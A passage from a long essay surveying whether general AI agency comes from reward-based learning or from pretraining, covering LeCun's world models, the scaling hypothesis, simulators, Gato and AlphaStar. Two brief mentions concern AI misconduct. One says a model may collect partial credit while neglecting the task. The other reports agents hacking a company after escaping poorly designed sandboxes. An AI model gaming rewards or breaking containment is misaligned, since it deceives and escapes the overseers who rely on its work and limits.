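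The count also doesn't measure usefulness, because some of the surprise in a text is nothing a model could learn from. Patel notes that the right way to finish "Bob's favorite color is" depends on Bob, but training pushes the model towards whatever someone happened to write. LeCun made a similar concession in his early slides, where he called the millions of bits in predictive learning "unreliable". A reward carries very little information, but that information is about success at the task, which is exactly what the developer wants to know about.

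Developers can try to get more information out of each rollout by giving partial credit. A finer score could in principle carry several bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. The model may also learn to collect the partial credit and neglect the task. In *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, an engineer describes small experiments in which training with step-by-step rewards failed completely. Supervised learning needed two episodes, while pass-or-fail RL needed more as the problem grew, about ten times as many as supervised learning at a problem size of 100. The theory predicts 6.6 times as many at that size, so the agreement is only rough.

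*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, provides a stronger test. It examines low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes a model's parameters and trains a small set of extra ones that adjust them. If RL provides about one bit per rollout, even a very small set should have room for everything the model learns. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which by that estimate provides at most about 320,000 bits. Training the smallest possible LoRA, which had 3 million parameters (less than a two-thousandth of the model), worked as well as training the whole model. A larger experiment with another model and harder problems gave nearly the same result. In supervised learning, by contrast, small LoRAs did worse than full training once the dataset became too large for them.

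This result could have come out differently, so it is good evidence that RL on such problems stores very little information. The experiments covered only mathematics, and a developer who trains one model on many kinds of task may need more capacity. Thinking Machines Lab also extends the calculation to DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which made 5.3 million attempts in training and therefore received at most 5.3 million bits. A low-rank LoRA could hold that too, and the lab predicts that one would reproduce R1-Zero's result.

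### How a few bits can matter

If reward provides so little information, it is puzzling that RL works as well as it does on language models. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author labels speculative, discusses this puzzle and notes that RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands of training steps, with strong gains sometimes appearing within ten.

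The essay's best evidence is a comparison between RL and imitation. A developer can collect a model's own successful rollouts and train the model to predict them, which corrects it at every token. According to the essay, this works less well than RL even though it provides many more bits of feedback. The essay's explanation is that most tokens in a successful rollout have little to do with why it succeeded, so predicting them all obscures the useful signal, while a reward depends only on success.

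A few bits can also have a large effect when they select among existing options. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one book from a library of a million, though far too few to write one. On this view, pretraining supplies the options and reward selects among them, and we can infer little from the small size of the reward signal about how much the selection matters.

The same reasoning explains why RL from scratch was so slow. An Atari agent had to learn to see, to control the game and to win, all from the score. It also explains why developers put so much effort into mid-training, which raises the model's success rate enough for it to learn from rewards. Patel reaches a similar conclusion from the entropy formula. Much of the improvement from a random model to a competent one happens at pass rates far below 1%, where rewards provide almost no information, so something other than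 reward has to get the model through that range.

The reply therefore weakens LeCun's argument from the small size of the reward signal, because a signal that carries few bits may still be decisive for what a system can do. But it strengthens his argument for putting prediction first, because the signal can be decisive only after the system has learned to predict, at least with present methods.

Ord thinks the shortage of bits will limit how broadly RL improves models. He expects great skill at the tasks developers choose to train, but fewer of the unplanned abilities that appeared with each larger pretrained model. He cites DeepMind's Atari work, where training on one game usually interfered with learning another. According to the 2026 essay, RL indeed doesn't generalise far, but neither does prediction, which only seems to because text covers so many subjects. If so, RL on a wide enough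 range of tasks might also achieve some breadth, though it would take a lot of computation.

### A cake made of video

LeCun meant the cake analogy to describe machines that learn by watching the world, though it is natural to read it as a forecast of pretrained language models. In his early slides, he described common sense as the missing ingredient in AI, which a machine would acquire by learning to predict what it observed. For example, someone who hears that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too large knows that "it" means the trophy, because they know how objects and containers behave. LeCun wanted machines to learn that kind of knowledge from video, much as babies learn about gravity and solid objects before they can talk.

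LeCun would then use the predictions for planning. His 2019 slides illustrate how this might work with a system for motorway driving. One network learned from overhead recordings of real traffic to predict how the cars around a given vehicle would move. A second network then learned to drive inside these predictions. Training simulated 20 steps ahead and adjusted this network to reduce a penalty that rose when the car left its lane or came too close to another. The researchers had to add a penalty for uncertainty, because otherwise the second network steered into situations where the predictions were unreliable but happened to look safe. The system learned to drive without any real trials, but the test was limited because the other cars came from a recording and couldn't react to it.

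Prediction worked best on text. LeCun noticed this early, and in the 2019 slides he rated self-supervised learning as working "great" for language and "so-so" for images. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview for the journal *Daedalus*, he says he had worked on video for at least ten years in the belief that "if we can do video, we can do everything". He was surprised that such a simple kind of prediction worked so well for text.

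LeCun attributes the difference between text and video to the number of possible outcomes. A language model can't predict the next word with certainty, but it can assign a probability to every word in a finite list. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame. A system that must predict a single frame tends to produce a blurry average of all the plausible futures. Self-supervised prediction did become the bulk of training, as LeCun expected, but he was wrong about which data would make it work first.

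### The 2022 answer to "Reward Is Enough"

LeCun set out his full design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper posted on OpenReview. An actor proposes a series of actions, and a world model predicts their results. A cost module then gives the predicted results a single score for discomfort. Part of this module is fixed, like pain and hunger, and part of it learns to estimate future discomfort. The actor revises its plan until the predicted discomfort is as low as possible, carries out the first action and plans again.

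The paper's example is a car that takes a bend too fast. An RL system may need thousands of trials to learn to avoid this, whereas a person can foresee the skid from a general sense of how heavy objects move. In LeCun's design, the agent can also calculate how a small change to the steering would change the predicted cost, and adjust its plan in the direction that lowers it. An ordinary RL agent can't calculate how its reward would change in this way, so it has to act and observe the reward it receives.

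To avoid blurry predictions, the world model predicts in an abstract form that leaves out whatever it can't predict. It might predict that a tree will sway, for instance, but not where each leaf will be. LeCun calls this a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. The system could make prediction trivial by representing everything identically, so training has to force it to keep as much information as it can.

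LeCun answers Silver and colleagues by name in a section headed "Reward is not enough". He agrees that an RL agent with a world model could need far fewer trials, but asks how the agent would acquire that model. If it does so by predicting what it will observe, he argues, it trains most of its parameters on observations, and reward "plays a relatively minor role".

LeCun's argument contradicts "Reward Is Enough" less than it seems to. "Reward Is Enough" is about what abilities are for, while LeCun's argument is about where an agent's parameters get their information. Everything LeCun's agent does serves to lower a single cost, which his paper describes as a negative reward, so the agent would fit the reward-is-enough hypothesis well. He disagrees with the learning conjecture, because he thinks trial and error is far too slow to build the model of the world that an agent needs.

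In the same paper, LeCun argues against relying on larger language models. He writes that converting everything into tokens suits text but not video, and that these models can reason only in very limited ways because they don't search for the best course of action. He adds that giving them a new goal on the fly is "essentially impossible". But people now give language-model agents a new goal by typing a sentence, and the agents work on it for hours, though these agents have also been through fine-tuning and RL, and LeCun was writing about prediction alone. In *Meta's AI guru LeCun*, a 2022 interview, he said that large-scale token prediction "may be a component of a future intelligent system", but that it lacked essential pieces. He also maintained that RL would never be enough either.

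### LeCun on reasoning models

In slides for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun (2024) wrote that language models "do not really reason" and do not really plan. One of his reasons was that they perform a fixed number of computational steps between input and output. Reasoning models, which appeared six months later, get around this limit by writing out a chain of thought. Each token takes another pass through the network, so a hard problem can receive far more computation than an easy one.

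LeCun has since adjusted the argument. In the *Daedalus* interview, he says some systems now produce many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, and that these are "no longer pure LLMs". He calls this "a very primitive form" of search. He would prefer a system to search among abstract representations, as he believes people do, rather than strings of words.

His description covers only some of these models. A model trained by RLVR can also search within a single attempt, by trying an approach, detecting a mistake and going back. Thinking Machines Lab saw backtracking and self-checking develop during its RL runs, even when it trained only a small LoRA. Searching through words may well be inefficient, but language models have achieved more with it than one would expect from LeCun's 2024 slides.

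LeCun now accepts that language models do well at programming and mathematics. Speaking in Seoul in October 2026, he attributed this to the predictable sequences in such work, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Predictability doesn't seem the best explanation, since a new proof is hardly predictable before someone finds it. LeCun gives a better one in the *Daedalus* interview, which is that a computer can check programs and proofs, so the system can rate its own attempts. On that explanation, reward deserves a good part of the credit for these successes.

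LeCun has said less about agents. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain the agents. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which is hard to reconcile with his view in 2022 that such models could barely be given a goal.

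### The bet on world models

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving, and founded AMI Labs to build world models. The company's seed funding was a reported $1 billion (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). LeCun considers language models a dead end on the way to real intelligence because text contains too little of the physical world. Sutton has also called them a dead end, but his objection is that they stop learning once people start using them.

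At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun argued that a four-year-old has taken in more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot has from all the text online. Hinton makes the same argument, but compares observation with rewards instead of a chatbot's text. Like any count of bits, LeCun's comparison doesn't measure how useful the information is. Much of what a child sees is repetition. A page of a physics textbook may be more useful for some purposes than an afternoon of looking at the kitchen floor, though less useful for others, such as learning to walk.

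His evidence from robotics is more persuasive. In Seoul he pointed out that a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, or a robot that can do a new job without training. If general agency has to include physical environments, current systems fall well short of it. The evidence shows that success with language hasn't closed this gap, but not that video prediction will.

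AMI's approach has only recently begun to produce results. In October 2026, LeCun and colleagues published H-JEPA. 凤凰网's *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026) describes it as the first complete and reproducible version of the layered design in the 2022 paper. Each layer predicts over a different span of time, and planning runs from the top down. For a trip from Beijing to Shanghai, the top layer would select the train, the next would plan how to reach the station, and the lowest would select which foot to move first. If the system planned every footstep from the outset, small errors would accumulate and there would be too many combinations to search.

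Later that month, LeCun and Randall Balestriero published a study of a small model trained on well-chosen data. They say it forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size (Cadot, 2026, *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*). That would support LeCun's view that the kind of data matters more than model size. However, a good picture of the world is only one part of his 2022 design, and he told *Daedalus* that the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" before machines have the kind of intelligence he wants.

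## The case that predicting text gives general ability

LeCun expected a machine to learn about the world by predicting video, and then to plan with a separate system. Other researchers drew a bolder conclusion from language models, arguing that a large enough model trained to predict human text would learn to reason, plan and act, because people do all of these things in writing. RL plays a small part in both accounts. In the second, the model learns to plan from text, so it needs no separate planner, and RL only has to direct abilities the model already has.

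The best-known statement of this view is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), which the independent writer Gwern Branwen wrote in response to GPT-3. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to predict text, but people could teach it a new task by putting a few examples in the prompt. Branwen took this as evidence that larger networks trained on more varied data would keep developing more sophisticated behaviour. His hypothesis also covers RL, and his examples include game-playing agents and a robot hand. His narrower "pretraining thesis" is about text.

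### Why prediction might require reasoning

The pretraining thesis starts from the fact that human writing depends on logic, causes and effects, and people's intentions. A model can predict some of it from crude patterns, but once it has learned those, fixing the remaining errors takes understanding. Gwern illustrates this with rough figures for the average number of bits of surprise left in each character of English, drawn partly from watching small networks train.

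| What the model has learned | Bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is | about 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3–4 |
| Which words tend to occur together | just under 3 |
| Word order that makes sense | about 2 |
| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1–2 |
| As much as a human reader | about 0.7 |

The later improvements in prediction look tiny. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit, or about 0.014 bits per character over 73 characters. Knowing that ice cream in a freezer will freeze rather than melt, or that a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead, saves even less on average. Gwern concludes that the last bits are the most valuable, and that a model as good as people at predicting any text would have to understand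 what people understand.

When there is little text to predict, memorising it takes less space than learning a general method. A network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it needs for a general method of addition. The internet contains far more sums than that, so with enough data the general method takes less space.

This argument complicates LeCun's case that pretraining provides far more information than reward. If the most valuable bits are also the rarest, most of the information in pretraining is about spelling and word order, and pretraining's advantage over reward is smaller than a count of bits suggests.

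Gwern had doubts about the thesis himself. He compares it to a magic trick, because it shows that a perfect predictor would be intelligent but not that anyone could build one. The necessary text might not exist, or the model might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. OpenAI's measurements made him take it more seriously. The model's loss, or prediction error, fell smoothly as the computation used in training increased:

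$$L = 2.57 \times C^{-0.048}$$

Here $C$ is measured in petaflop/s-days, each a million billion operations a second for a day. GPT-3 used 3,640 of them, which gives a loss of 1.73. That is only about twice OpenAI's estimate of the computation used for AlphaGo Zero. Each tenfold increase in computation reduces the loss by about 10%, so a model with a thousand times as much as GPT-3 would reach 1.24. Gwern extrapolates, in a way he admits is irresponsible, that matching human prediction would take about 2.2 million times as much as GPT-3.

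The formula predicts a model's loss but not what the model could do. Gwern asks what abilities the next large improvement would bring, and answers, "I don't know." The thesis therefore forecast that better text prediction would lead toward general agency, but not how much better it would need to be.

### Learning every behaviour and asking for the best

In *Just Ask for Generalization*, the robotics researcher Eric Jang (2021) applies the same idea to problems that researchers normally solve with RL. He imagines training one robot to do millions of tasks and calls RL "not a great data sponge". Supervised learning can immediately use a demonstration of the right action, while RL has to estimate how well the robot's current behaviour works. Measuring the success rate on a single task to within a couple of percent can take thousands of trials. By Jang's estimate, which he calls "hand-wavy",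 the number of extra rollouts grows with the variety of starting situations multiplied by the variety of possible actions.

His alternative is to learn from many agents, good and bad, and label each attempt with its result. A system called Decision Transformer does this by learning

$$p(a \mid s, R)$$

the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$, given that a total reward of $R$ follows. The user then asks for a high $R$, and the model predicts what a successful agent would do. The AlphaStar team had found something similar in StarCraft, where imitating players of all standards, with labels for their skill, worked better than imitating only the experts.

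Jang's method replaces the RL algorithm but still needs a reward, since someone has to score the attempts. It also needs data that contains something close to the behaviour the user asks for. A Decision Transformer trained on random movements of simulated robots reached about 4% of the performance of one trained on expert data.

Jang gives D-REX as an example of a system that improves on its data. D-REX starts with a mediocre agent, adds different amounts of noise to its actions, and treats noisier attempts as worse. It then trains a second model to rank the attempts, and this model can also rank attempts better than any the agent has made. So the data doesn't have to include the best behaviour, as long as it shows the difference between better and worse.

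In a follow-up, *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021), Jang suggested that language models could supply other fields, including robotics, with this ability to generalise.

### How a predictor can act

To predict the next email from a tenant who is trying to get her landlord to repair the boiler, a model has to keep track of what she wants, what she has already tried and how the landlord responded. If a program sends the predicted email and adds the landlord's reply to the text, the model is pursuing the repair, even though nobody trained it to get boilers repaired.

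Gwern describes training on human text as imitation learning, in which a system learns to act from records of what others did. He argues that "a sufficiently accurate simulation of an agent just is an agent". His example is SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to work out the steps for fetching a can of Coke. The language model chose among skills that engineers had trained separately, so SayCan is better evidence that predicting text gives the ability to plan than that it gives the ability to act physically.

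He also doubts that removing human writing from the training data would reliably prevent agency. People predict a river's course most easily by treating it as if it were trying to get downhill, and a network trained on many physical systems might learn the same shortcut. This is much more speculative than his argument about human text, and he says the amount of data needed is an empirical question.

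The pseudonymous researcher Janus gave a different account in the September 2022 essay "Simulators". Janus calls the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. The model need not share its characters' aims, just as the laws of physics apply to people but don't contain their aims. A language model can write both sides of a negotiation, or end the scene just as one character is about to win. In pretraining, the model predicts existing text and never influences what comes next, so it has no direct incentive to steer events. Janus concludes that a predictor can produce agents with any goal and any level of skill up to its own.

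In *Janus' Simulators*, Alexander retells a case in which a user asked a model a question and got a poor answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The first time, the model had continued the kind of text in which such a question usually appears.

Gwern prefers to describe the model as an agent that cares only about playing roles. Janus compares that to calling physics an agent that cares only about obeying its own laws. They agree that a prompted model can pursue goals, so how long it pursues them matters more to the question of where general agency comes from than which description we choose. A character exists only while the text sustains it, which may be too brief for general agency.

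### Gato and the scaling debate

*A Generalist Agent* (2022) describes Gato, a DeepMind system that extended prediction from text to action. DeepMind turned text, images, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into a single stream of tokens, and trained one network on it much as it would train a language model. The network learned to predict only the outputs it would have to produce, such as words and actions. It was trained on 604 tasks, and with a single set of parameters it could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

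Gato's results were broad but uneven. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) reports that it did worse than specialist RL agents on their own tasks, but about as well as the best existing system in robotics. Its input was too short to hold the examples it needed to learn a new task from a prompt, so DeepMind had to train it further. It then did better than a copy of the network trained only on the new task, except on Atari's *Boxing*.

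O'Reilly's *Scaling False Peaks* judges that Gato succeeded in its stated aim of showing that one agent could learn many tasks and adapt to more with little extra data. Gato is weaker evidence that prediction can replace reward, because many of the records it learned from came from agents that had already acquired their skills through RL.

A successor, described in *RoboCat* (2023), learned 253 robot tasks with much the same training method. It needed 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of each new real-world task, given by people operating the robot remotely. It could then generate more data for the next round of training, a modest form of learning from experience.

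Gato also led to the most confident claim about scale. Nando de Freitas, a lead researcher at DeepMind, wrote on Twitter on 14 May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" In the full thread, which The Next Web printed, he said that artificial general intelligence would come from solving a list of scaling problems. The list included better memory, new kinds of data, more efficient computation and "on/offline", which apparently means learning with and without live interaction, so his view still leaves plenty of room for RL.

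He was responding to an opinion piece on the same site that compared Gato to a games console storing 600 games. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of deep learning, added that such systems combined moments of brilliance with complete incomprehension. The console comparison understates Gato's ability to apply what it had learned to new tasks, since storing one game doesn't make a console better at another. But Marcus was right that a system can handle many tasks without being reliable, and Gato had not shown that it was reliable.

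### Borrowed goals and borrowed knowledge

Silver and colleagues objected in 2021 that prediction provides no principle for choosing actions. Janus and Jang answer that the user can supply the goal by describing a character or asking for a result. This explains how a predictor can start a task, but not why it would finish. Pretraining never corrects a model for failing at a task. On a long job, the model also has to continue from its own mistakes, and the most likely continuation of a flawed attempt may well contain more mistakes.

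The other half of the objection is that a predictor can't go beyond what is in its data. A model trained on every medical textbook, if asked for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, might only repeat what people have already written about cures. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, rejected this limit in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), an interview recorded the day after GPT-4's release. He called text "a projection of the world" and said that a model learns something about the process that produced the text.

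Later that month Sutskever told Patel that you could ask a good enough model what a person of great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person existed, he said, the model could extrapolate from what it had learned about ordinary people. He claimed this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, has pointed out that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. For example, someone can choose two large primes, multiply them, and write the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes, a model would have to factorise the product. So predicting human text can require more than human ability.

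Yudkowsky's argument is sound, but it only covers what perfect prediction would require, and a real model may get the factors wrong. Sutskever's argument is about what a model would actually do. Its weak point is that pretraining never tests the extrapolation, because the text contains no answers by people wiser than anyone who has lived, only ordinary writers' attempts to imagine them.

By contrast, the LessWrong forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that models larger than GPT-3 would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities, though they might one day become parts of a general system. Language models have since proved new theorems, which is hard to reconcile with that forecast. But these models were also trained with RL, so their success doesn't show that prediction alone would have been enough.

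### The role left for reinforcement learning

The holders of this view expected quite different things from a later stage of RL.

| Holder | Expected role for RL |
|---|---|
| Gwern, 2020 | Training an agent on thousands of tasks, with a large pretrained model as its backbone |
| Jang, 2021 | Very little, because a predictive model can supply the best behaviour on request |
| De Freitas, 2022 | Unspecified |
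| Janus, 2022 | Changing which characters the model produces |
| Sutskever, 2023 | Training models on their own outputs, with people doing perhaps 1% of the teaching |

Gwern raised his version as a question about the future, not a firm forecast. In the same essay he joked that the layers of LeCun's cake were "finally rising", but LeCun's analogy makes RL only the cherry on top, and training with RL on thousands of tasks gives it a bigger role than that suggests. Sutskever told Patel that "dedicated training" would help with reasoning over many steps, and that the AI that reached general intelligence would probably combine prediction with older ideas. The rise of heavy RL counts most against Jang's version.

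Alexander describes the change that RLHF makes in Janus's terms. Developers discourage the model from producing bad characters until it produces only one, the helpful assistant. A mathematical result makes this idea more precise. Developers often penalise a model during RL for moving away from its pretrained behaviour. If training reached the best possible balance between the reward and the penalty, the probability of a response $x$ would be

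$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(x)$ is its probability before RL, $r(x)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. RL then only reweights responses that the model could already give. With $\beta$ at 1, an extra point of reward makes a response about 2.7 times as likely relative to the others.

Developers have used penalties as small as 0.001. At that strength, if one response's reward is just 0.01 higher than another's, RL makes it about 22,000 times as likely relative to the other as it was before. RL could then make typical responses out of ones the pretrained model would almost never have given, so even a stage that only directs existing abilities could greatly change what a model does.

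### Revisions after 2023

Gwern has changed his position least. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he judged that the hypothesis "holds up". In October 2025 he returned to his question about using a pretrained model as the backbone of an RL agent and added the answer "Roughly, yes." That answer supports his forecast about combining pretraining with RL more than it supports the pretraining thesis, since the combined system also learns from reward.

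Sutskever's change was more public. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, he said that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end". His reason was that computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet" (Dastin 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*). He suggested that models might generate new data or compare several answers before choosing one. He called the systems of the time "very slightly agentic" (*OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever believes superintelligent AI will be ‘unpredictable’*). He also said that deep learning had mostly reproduced human intuition, the processing people do in a tenth of a second, and had only begun to reason (CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI reasoning*).

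Sutskever was already concerned about a shortage of data in 2023, when he told Patel that the data would run out one day. His doubts about how well models generalise were a bigger change. In 2023, he had argued that predicting the next token well meant understanding the reality behind it. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared them with a 15-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and avoids mistakes that models still make.

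He now attributes much of pretraining's success to the amount of data and to developers not having to choose it carefully. In RL they have to choose the tasks, and he suspects they choose ones that resemble the tests on which they want high scores. He compares the resulting models to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice. He would expect a student who did well after 100 hours to have a better career. His criticism therefore applies to RL as well as pretraining.

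Sutskever also doubts that prediction supplies everything an agent needs. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever suggests that emotions act as a value function, which lets a person judge early on whether things are going well. When Patel asked whether a model might pick this up from pretraining, Sutskever said it could, but that this was "not 100% obvious". He expects explicit value functions to make RL more efficient, but thinks RL could achieve the same results more slowly without them.

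Sutskever thinks pretraining led people to imagine general intelligence as a finished system that can already do every job. He thinks this "overshot the target", since humans lack most of the knowledge such a system would have and learn what they need as they go. He describes the possible product of his company, Safe Superintelligence, as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who could learn programming or medicine on the job. That is close to what Sutton wants from an agent, though Sutskever has not said publicly how he would train such a system.

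## Whether reward works without a pretrained start

Several people who build agents combine the two predictions. They think reward produces general agency, but only in a system that already knows a great deal. If they are right, pretraining is necessary in practice, and RL does much more than refine what pretraining produced. The evidence covers how far RL got when it began with little or no human data, and how much its results depend on the model developers start from.

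### The case for prior knowledge

In *The Second Half* (2025), Shunyu Yao, who built some of the first agents based on language models, argues that RL agents failed to generalize because they lacked the prior knowledge that pretraining on language later supplied. He divides RL into the algorithm, the environment and the priors, which are whatever the agent knows beforehand. For decades, researchers worked mostly on the algorithm. OpenAI later turned to the environment, expecting a good algorithm to produce general intelligence once every game and website became a training environment. Its agents learned to play the video game Dota and control a robot hand, but they never came close to using a computer, and skill in one domain did not carry over to another. Yao writes that with the right priors in place, the RL algorithm "might be the most trivial part".

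Yao's early work suggests that pretraining followed by RL was not enough either. In 2019, he trained GPT-2 to play text-based games. The agent, CALM, took millions of RL steps to improve at a single game, and the skill did not transfer to new ones. Yao concluded that CALM lacked the option to think. By contrast, a person who enters a dangerous dungeon in an unfamiliar game reasons that they need a weapon, that none is in sight, and that a locked chest might hold one.

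In classical RL theory, letting an agent write out such thoughts before it acts is a bad idea, because thoughts change nothing in the world and there are endlessly many of them. Yao compares this to a choice between two boxes, one of which holds $1 million. Adding infinitely many empty boxes would cut the expected winnings from $500,000 to nothing. He suggests that a pretrained model can still choose well because it was trained on text containing many similar thoughts, though he calls this an intuition and admits he can't fully make sense of it. GPT-2 was also far smaller than later models, so CALM's failure may have been due as much to too little pretraining as to the lack of written reasoning.

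In OpenAI's early years, Andrej Karpathy worked on an agent that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025) that the project came "way too early". An agent that starts by pressing keys at random rarely earns a reward, so it can use vast amounts of computing power without learning anything. Karpathy said "you have to get the language model first", and developers now start from one when they train agents to use computers.

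Patel objected that animals manage without language or labels. Karpathy replied that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, so evolution must have built in much of what it needs. He calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach a point where RL can start. Patel answered that the human genome holds only about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every synapse, so evolution seems to provide a way of learning rather than knowledge. Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pretraining supplies both facts and general procedures, such as learning from examples in the prompt, and that the facts may even hold models back. He would like to remove some of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

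This distinction affects how strongly the combined view supports pretraining on text in particular. Human text is the obvious source of facts about the world, but procedures for learning and solving problems might also come from other kinds of training, including training by reward.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, treats the two methods more equally. In 2017, he wrote an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which he described to Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). The hypothesis is that clever techniques matter little compared with a short list of things such as the amount of computation, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that can "scale to the moon". Predicting text is one such objective and reaching a goal is another. Amodei says Anthropic now sees the same steady gains from RL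 as it did from pretraining. On a wide variety of tasks, scores rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of training adds about the same amount.

Amodei also expects RL to generalise more widely as its training tasks broaden, as pretraining did. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and predicted other kinds of text badly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. RL started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. Patel asked why developers build so many separate training environments if models can already learn on the fly. Amodei answered that the environments aren't meant to cover every skill, just as pretraining doesn't cover every possible sentence.

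Unlike Yao, Amodei attributes breadth to varied training, whatever the objective. If he is right, the only reason for prediction to come first is that varied text already existed, while varied tasks had to be built. His evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Patel pointed out that nobody had published a scaling law for RL comparable to the ones for pretraining.

### Three attempts with little or no text

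Karpathy, Amodei and Sutskever are credited on OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), a platform that let an agent use a computer as a person does, by looking at screen pixels and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. It launched with a thousand environments, including Flash games, browser tasks and *Grand Theft Auto V*. OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. This goal was close to the learning conjecture that Silver and colleagues published four and a half years later.

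The first results were much narrower than the goal: RL succeeded at individual tasks, with no sign yet of an agent that could carry its skills to new ones. After an hour of training, an agent scored +17 at a very fast version of *Pong*, where scores run from −21 to 21 and people scored −11. RL also worked on several racing games. The browser tasks included 80 small tests, ranging from clicking a particular button to replying to a message in a simulated email program. On some of these, RL ran into "difficult exploration problems", the problem Karpathy describes, and OpenAI was already solving them by training the agent to copy recordings of people. OpenAI later directed Universe's users to its Retro Contest instead.

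Universe is only weak evidence against the learning conjecture because the attempt was small by later standards. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a reward function, and an hour of training is very little.

AlphaStar was a far larger effort, and it relied on human games from the start. Google DeepMind (2019) first trained the network to predict players' actions from anonymised recordings of StarCraft II. The resulting agent beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent, roughly a gold-level player, in 95% of games. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* describes how RL then trained it to win against a varied league of opponents. Every league began with agents that had learned from people. In the final system, imitation alone produced an agent that ranked above 84% of human players. With RL, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players, according to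 Google DeepMind (2019).

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says AlphaStar trained on 971,000 human games. At ten minutes each, that is about 18.5 years of continuous play. The essay takes this as a sign that AlphaStar could not have learned the game from reward alone. Whether or not it could have, DeepMind chose not to rely on reward alone in its most ambitious game project, two years after AlphaZero had learned without human games.

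AlphaStar could still play only StarCraft, and it used a separate network for each of the three races a player can choose. The human recordings it started from contained only that game, so starting from human data doesn't by itself lead to breadth. If pretraining on text is the source of a language model's breadth, the reason must be that the text covers so much, not simply that people produced it.

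The best evidence that reward works without human data comes from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023). The team trained an agent called AdA from random parameters in XLand, a simulated 3D world with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Each task has its own goal, layout and rules. One rule, for example, might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with new objects when the two come close together. Some rules are hidden, so the agent has to experiment.

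AdA gets several trials of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. It keeps its memory when the world resets between trials, so if it wastes the first trial on a dead end, it can avoid that dead end in the second. Training with reward teaches the network to use its memory well in this way. At test time its parameters stay fixed, and it learns a new task entirely from what it remembers. GPT-3 learned from examples in a prompt in much the same sense, but AdA acquired the ability without any text.

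The team selected tasks at the edge of AdA's ability from a pool of 25 billion, because most random tasks are either too easy or too hard for it to learn anything from. AdA trained for 100 billion steps. For the first 4 billion, it also learned from a smaller agent that had learned from scratch by RL. The team then tested AdA and a group of people on 30 new tasks written by hand. AdA's median score rose about as fast as theirs from one trial to the next. This comparison slightly favors AdA, since the human players complained of lag. Extra trials also improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 further tasks, which were generated the same way as the training tasks.

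AdA was broadly capable, but only within XLand. It received its goals in an artificial code, used no natural language and acted for at most 300 steps per trial. People could solve a hand-written task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't. The team notes that this situation is extremely rare in XLand. A larger pool of tasks and a larger network both improved the results, as one would expect from the learning conjecture and Amodei's account. However, engineers had to design the variety that AdA learned from. To get a language model's breadth this way, they would need a world with something like the breadth of the internet.

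### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero started with

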